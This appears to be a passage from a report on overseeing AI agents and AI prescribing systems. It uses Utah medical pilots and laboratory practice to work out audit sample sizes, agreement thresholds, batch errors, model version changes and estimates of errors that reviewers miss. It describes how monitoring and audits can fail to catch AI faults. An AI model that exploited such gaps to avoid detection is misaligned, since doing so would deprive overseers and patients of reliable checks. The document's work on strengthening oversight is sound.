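| Samples | Weekly review of a sample | Monthly audit of at least 10%, plus every reported adverse event or disagreement |

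Suppose physicians review n independent cases and find no errors. The highest error rate u that is still plausible, at the usual 95 percent level, is the one that would produce a clean run only one time in 20:

(1 − u)^n = 0.05

For large n, u is close to 3 ÷ n. The last column of the next table shows the results if reviewers notice only a third of errors, roughly as the primary care doctors did with faulty AI drafts in the simulation described earlier.

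| Cases with no error found | Highest plausible error rate, perfect reviewers | Highest plausible error rate, reviewers who catch a third |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 8.9% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

A hundred clean cases are thus a reasonable basis for letting the system prescribe a mild cream while physicians check its work the same day, but a poor basis for ending those checks. Reviewing only a sample of cases after several hundred clean ones is easier to defend, provided the reviewers are good at finding mistakes.

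The state's threshold of 95 percent agreement lets physicians object to five of the first 100 prescriptions, and the true rate of objections could then be as high as 10 percent. If every objection marks a real error, 95 percent agreement justifies release only when an error does less than 19 times as much harm as a correct prescription does good. That seems plausible for acne creams. Legion Health's refill system must escalate signs of suicidality or mania, and the Utah Office of AI Policy sets a stricter standard for it. Physicians must agree with more than 98 percent of its first 250 requests and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000. On the same assumption, those thresholds justify release when an error does less than 49 and 99 times as much harm, respectively, as a correct prescription does good.

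Random audits detect common faults slowly and are likely to miss rare ones. If the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians audit 100 at random, a fault that affects 1 percent of prescriptions has a 63 percent chance of appearing in a month's sample. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take three months, by which time about 30 patients would have had the wrong treatment. A fault that affects one prescription in 1,000 has a 10 percent chance of appearing each month. The state's other rule, which requires review of every reported adverse event, is therefore important because it directs reviewers to the cases where errors are most likely.

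The audit should also use a fair measure of agreement. In the first five months of Doctronic's pilot, the first physician agreed with 91 percent of the renewals that the system recommended. A second physician then reviewed the cases in which the first had asked for more information, and at least one of the two approved 97 percent of all recommended renewals. The second figure could not be lower than the first, because the second physician did not review the renewals that the first had approved, including any approved wrongly. An unbiased audit would send the second physician both the approved renewals and those needing more information, without revealing what the first had decided. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, and the state has begun an independent evaluation.

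### Agents act as well as inform

A preliminary result has no effect until a doctor acts on it, and the doctor may recognize that it is wrong, as in the case of the supposed fungus. When an agent deletes files or sends payments, there is no such person to catch a mistake before it causes harm.

This strengthens the case for controls in software. The ban on irreversible actions and the holds by risk class matter more for an agent than for a laboratory report, and a status is useful only if a program refuses to proceed without the right one. Laboratories often use written cautions, but nobody would read them here. Audits and records of use still help to repair a database or refund a customer, but they come too late for irreversible actions. Agents can still have the right to defer, as long as the software leaves the action undone while the case waits.

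### Errors that come in batches

The audit arithmetic assumes that each case is a separate test, but the same model handles all of them. Suppose Nolla's 500 patients fall into 50 kinds of case, and the system treats all ten patients of each kind alike. The physicians have then tested only 50 decisions. If they find no errors, the system could still be wrong on up to about 6 percent of the kinds, ten times the limit in the table.

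A fault may also affect a kind of patient who hasn't appeared yet. If one adult in 500 has a skin condition that the system always mistakes for acne, there is a 37 percent chance that none of the 500 patients has it. The overall error rate would be only 0.2 percent, but every patient with that condition would get the wrong treatment.

Laboratories use control samples to catch faults that affect a whole batch of results. A company could do the same by regularly giving its agent invented cases with known answers, including rare ones. It could also limit how many outputs the agent releases before the first audits are complete, which is what Nolla's patient limits do. When one fault can affect many outputs, the simple reading of sample sizes no longer holds, but the record of use becomes more valuable because one search could find every output from the faulty model.

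### Models that change

If a developer replaced its model yesterday, the previous six months of audits are weak evidence of how the new one performs. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate at 51 percent, down from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two months later, the firm put GPT-6.2 Astra's rate at 59 percent, but it had changed its set of questions in between, so the two Astra figures aren't strictly comparable.

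An upgrade can also improve a model overall while making it worse at one job. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' general index but 14 points lower on a test of answering questions about code, because it more often left out key facts. A company that used the model to explain its software to new staff might have accepted the upgrade because of the general score.

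ISO requires laboratories to recheck their automatic release rules after relevant system changes. The equivalent for an agent is to tie each permission to a specific model version. When the version changes, full review would resume until the new version had passed the control cases and its own first audits. In Utah, a severe adverse event or critical failure similarly stops automatic prescribing and puts physicians back in charge of every prescription. Returning to full review after every version change could easily become too expensive for a company whose supplier updates the model every few weeks. Such a company might restore full review only for its riskiest class and increase the samples elsewhere.

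Status labels, holds and the ban on irreversible actions can stay the same when the model changes, because they don't depend on past performance. A threshold for deferral may need to change, because it depends on how often the old model was right at a given confidence level, and a new model's answers at 90 percent confidence may be right more or less often.

### When no final result arrives

Laboratories can count their Gram stain errors because a later culture checks the result, but many agent outputs are never checked this way. Someone has to judge whether a research memo is sound, and a model's high scores on standard tests aren't enough to show that it is. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's own index of capabilities, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

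Expert judgement is a weaker reference than a culture result. The State of Utah reports that, in the early Doctronic data, clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with one another. That is encouraging, but the clinicians and the AI can all make the same mistake.

Companies can estimate how many errors reviewers miss by having two people review the same outputs separately. Suppose one finds 12 errors in a batch and the other finds ten, six of which are the same. The second reviewer found half of the errors that the first did, so they probably found about half of all the errors, which puts the total at about 20. Together they found 16 different errors, leaving about four that neither found. Utah's requirement for two independent physicians could supply such data. The estimate will be too low if some errors are hard for everyone to see, as they seem to have been for Anthropic's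 testers and its AI reviewer.

The company can also check its reviewers by planting errors, and for some work it can use evidence that arrives later. Customers who are still charged twice will eventually complain, so the company should look for those complaints and count them against the version of the code that caused them. Such evidence may never arrive for a strategy memo. The company then has no reliable value of p for the early-release formula, so it should decide how much to check the memo mainly by asking what it could still undo if the advice were wrong.
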